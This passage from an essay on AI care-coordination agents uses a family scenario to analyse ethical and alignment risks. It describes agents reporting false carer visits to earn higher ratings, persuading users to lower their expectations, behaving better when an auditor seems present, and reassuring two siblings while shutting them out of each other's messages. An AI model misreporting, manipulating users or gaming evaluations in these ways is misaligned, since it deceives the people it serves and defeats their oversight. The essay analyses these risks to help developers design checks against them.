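Ranisch and Salloch call their method informed speculation, and few clinics have yet tried such networks. They distinguish two kinds of consequence. Errors, privacy breaches and agents that take shortcuts are "morally relevant consequences", which people judge by existing standards. Ranisch and Salloch focus on "moral consequences", which are changes in the standards themselves.

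The distinction helps sort problems, but an agent can also take a shortcut by changing someone's standards. When carers are scarce, an agent rewarded for the family's satisfaction can find more carers or lead the family to expect fewer visits. The model that talked users out of their bookings did something similar on a small scale. An analyst who puts shortcuts and changed expectations in separate categories could overlook cases that belong in both.

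Ranisch and Salloch's suggestion for judging changes may help here. They start from the view that the purpose of medicine is healing, and argue that a new arrangement could be acceptable if it serves patients' health at least as well as the familiar one. By that standard, as by Dewey's, Mara's developer would judge the change by how her father is doing.

### Agents that deal with one another

Suppose that Mara's brother also has an agent, which reads the family updates and answers them. The two agents exchange friendly messages for two months. Each reports that relations are good, but neither Mara nor her brother has read anything the other wrote.

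Campedelli argues that actor-network theory suits such cases because it does not assume that a person must be at the centre. He takes from it a shared vocabulary for people and machines and the idea of translation, the process by which the parties adjust their interests to one another until the network is stable. A harmful outcome can then be attributed to the network as a whole, even if every agent in it works as intended.

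Campedelli distinguishes two ways groups of agents can come to do wrong. Someone may design them for crime, for instance by having one agent find lonely people online and another win their trust and extract their bank details. Wrongdoing may also emerge without anyone planning it. His examples of this include two cases involving much simpler systems than today's agents. Pricing algorithms in the German petrol market learned to keep prices high without an agreement, and in the stock market crash of 2010, automated traders reacting to one another helped wipe out about a trillion dollars in value within a short time.

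Actor-network theory works better here than it did for a single planner, since neither sibling's agent on its own explains the silence between them. But in these examples the theory only describes events after they have happened. A regulator could not have used Latour's vocabulary to predict which petrol stations were about to stop competing. That would require examining what each algorithm gains from its rival's response, or running the algorithms together. Campedelli himself calls for experiments on groups of agents, and warns that causes will be hard to trace because the agents and their interactions are opaque.

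Alignment research on groups of agents has the opposite gap. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 200 publications and notes that agents may pass on or transform values as they interact. It covers universal, national, industry and organisational values, but not those of individuals. The father's wish to keep his incontinence from his son is an individual value, and each exchange between the agents could disclose the incontinence.

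### Adding incentives and changed conditions

A developer who wants to anticipate an agent's strategies has to work out what its training rewards, and even a rough calculation can help. A starting point is the formal work on influence incentives, which deals with whether every best policy under an objective changes people's preferences.

Suppose the developer trains the agent on the scores out of ten that Mara gives its reports. An honest report that nobody could come on Wednesday night gets 3. A false report that someone came gets 9 if she doesn't check it and 0 if she does. If she checks a proportion *p* of the reports, a false one gets an average of 9(1 − *p*). This is more than the honest report's 3 unless she checks at least two thirds of them, and she checks hardly any. If the developer changes the score for a false report that she catches from 0 to −21, the average becomes 9 − 30*p*,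 and checking one report in five is enough to remove the false report's advantage.

The agent could instead persuade Mara that her father sleeps soundly and does not need anyone at night. If she agrees and gives the report an 8, a check will find no lie, so more frequent checks would only make persuasion a better option compared with lying. To remove this advantage, the developer has to score something that persuading Mara cannot change, such as whether the carers made the visits that the father and his doctor agreed on.

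The calculation shows what the training rewards, which may differ from what the agent learned, so the developer also needs to test the agent while changing one condition at a time. The developer could run the same 200 invented falls with the usual agency available and unavailable, with a trusting user and a sceptical one, and with and without signs that an auditor will read the log. If the agent admitted failure in 95% of the runs that mentioned an auditor and 60% of those that did not, 60% would be the better estimate for an ordinary night. Even that could be too high, because an agent may recognise a test from details the developer did not think to change.

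Williams and colleagues point out that only the developer can run some of these tests, because the cues that bring out the behaviour may appear only in situations like those used in training. Outside evaluators would need access to those situations.

Simulated users cannot show how strongly an agent affects real people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with human participants in the United States, Britain and India, on public policy, finance and health. The experiments measured how often a model used manipulative tactics (its propensity) separately from how far it changed people's beliefs and decisions (its efficacy). Some of these decisions had real stakes. An agent like Mara's would need different training if it manipulated people often but clumsily than if it did so rarely but usually succeeded.

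### Maps of delegation and people outside the conversation

Latour's exercise of imagining a device gone works as well for a planner as for a door closer, because it depends only on who used to do the work. Applied to the week of the fall, it shows what work Mara has handed over.

| What the agent did | How it happened before | What Mara gave up with the task |
|---|---|---|
| It chose which medical details to send. | Mara answered the agency's questions on the phone. | Her sense of what would embarrass her father |
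| It told her brother that all was well. | She rang him, usually upset. | The chance that he would hear it and offer to come |
| It moved her dentist appointment. | She moved it herself. | Noticing that this was the third time |
| It summarised the week. | She had lived through the week. | Any knowledge of what the summary omits |

The developer can use the map to help decide where the agent should stop and ask, and what to test first. The agent might ask before disclosing a diagnosis, for example, because that can't be easily reversed the way moving an appointment can. Testing could start where Mara has given up both the task and the means of noticing a mistake, since an unintended strategy could do the most harm there.

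The search for indirect stakeholders in value sensitive design matters more when the direct user is asleep. On Tuesday night, the agent dealt only with people other than its user. A clerk received more of a stranger's medical history than she wanted, and a carer changed her plans at short notice. The agent did all this because of the user's father, but nobody asked him whether he wanted company.

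These people can also supply evidence that doesn't come from the agent. Mara's father may not remember on Thursday whether anyone sat with him, but the carer will know, and the agency should have a record of it. Each month, the developer could ask a sample of carers and relatives what happened and compare their answers with the Sunday reports. They also need a way to reach Mara that does not go through her email, because the agent answers it.
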